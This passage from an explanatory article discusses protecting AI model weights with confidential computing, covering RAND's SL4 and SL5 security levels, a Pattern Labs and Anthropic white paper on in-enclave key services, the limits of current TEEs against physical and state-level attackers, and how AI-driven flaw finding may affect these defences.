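Professionals who protect AI weights tend to ask for confidential computing together with other defences. The idea goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, which defines five security levels. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, systems at the top two levels, SL4 and SL5, can withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. RAND recommends these two levels for models with dangerous capabilities.

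For both levels, RAND strongly recommended confidential computing once it was available, with three conditions. The TEE must protect against physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must be created and stored inside the TEE. The code that handles the weights must be specified in advance, audited and signed.

Current Intel and AMD servers do not meet the condition on physical attacks. An operator can add guards, seals and locked enclosures, but these are part of the building's security, not the TEE. The standard that many people cite as a reason to use confidential computing therefore requires protection that the main processor vendors do not sell.

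The condition on keys is also stricter than the usual arrangement, in which the developer keeps the key on its own system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key service would have to run inside the TEE, so that even the developer's staff could not copy the key. This is hard to build when the TEE has no permanent storage. In their white paper, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights, which would leave an attacker with a forged report much less time to use it. For SL5, they also include RAND's recommendation that the developer employ experts to look for unknown flaws in the hardware and software that protect the weights.

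The white paper appeared in June 2025, four months before TEE.fail. It listed physical attacks and stolen attestation keys among the risks, so the later attacks don't contradict its design, but they make the other defences more important. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) presents the design as a way to strengthen both the security of weights and the privacy of users' data.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives another reason to protect model weights and users' queries with the same system. If the weights can be decrypted only inside that system, a thief has to break it to get them, so the developer has a commercial reason to maintain defences it might otherwise neglect. The drawback is that one successful break can expose both the weights and the queries.

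Extra layers of defence work well if an attacker has to defeat each one separately. An intruder with a new AMD exploit, for example, still has to get terabytes of data past the network monitoring. But a state that controls the operator can switch off the monitoring, dismiss the guards and open the server, so several layers give little more protection against it than one. A developer aiming for SL5 therefore needs some defences that the operator doesn't control, such as its own key service or building.

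AI tools that find software flaws may change how strong each layer is. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, predicted in a June keynote that software would stop shipping with security bugs within two to five years, because developers would check all of it with very capable models. The advantage would reverse if the weights of such a model leaked, and Clinton called confidential computing "the control that protects the control". His summary of the talk doesn't discuss flaws in TEE firmware.

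The same AI tools could plausibly find flaws in the vendor's chips and firmware. A vendor could use a model to search its firmware for errors like the one in Nvidia's signed loading program, with the advantage of having the source code. Attackers could search whatever code they can obtain, including the decrypted microcode that Skyfall exposed. If both sides improve, the vendor can fix flaws that an update can repair before attackers exploit them, but permanent flaws will remain in servers already sold, however quickly an AI finds them.
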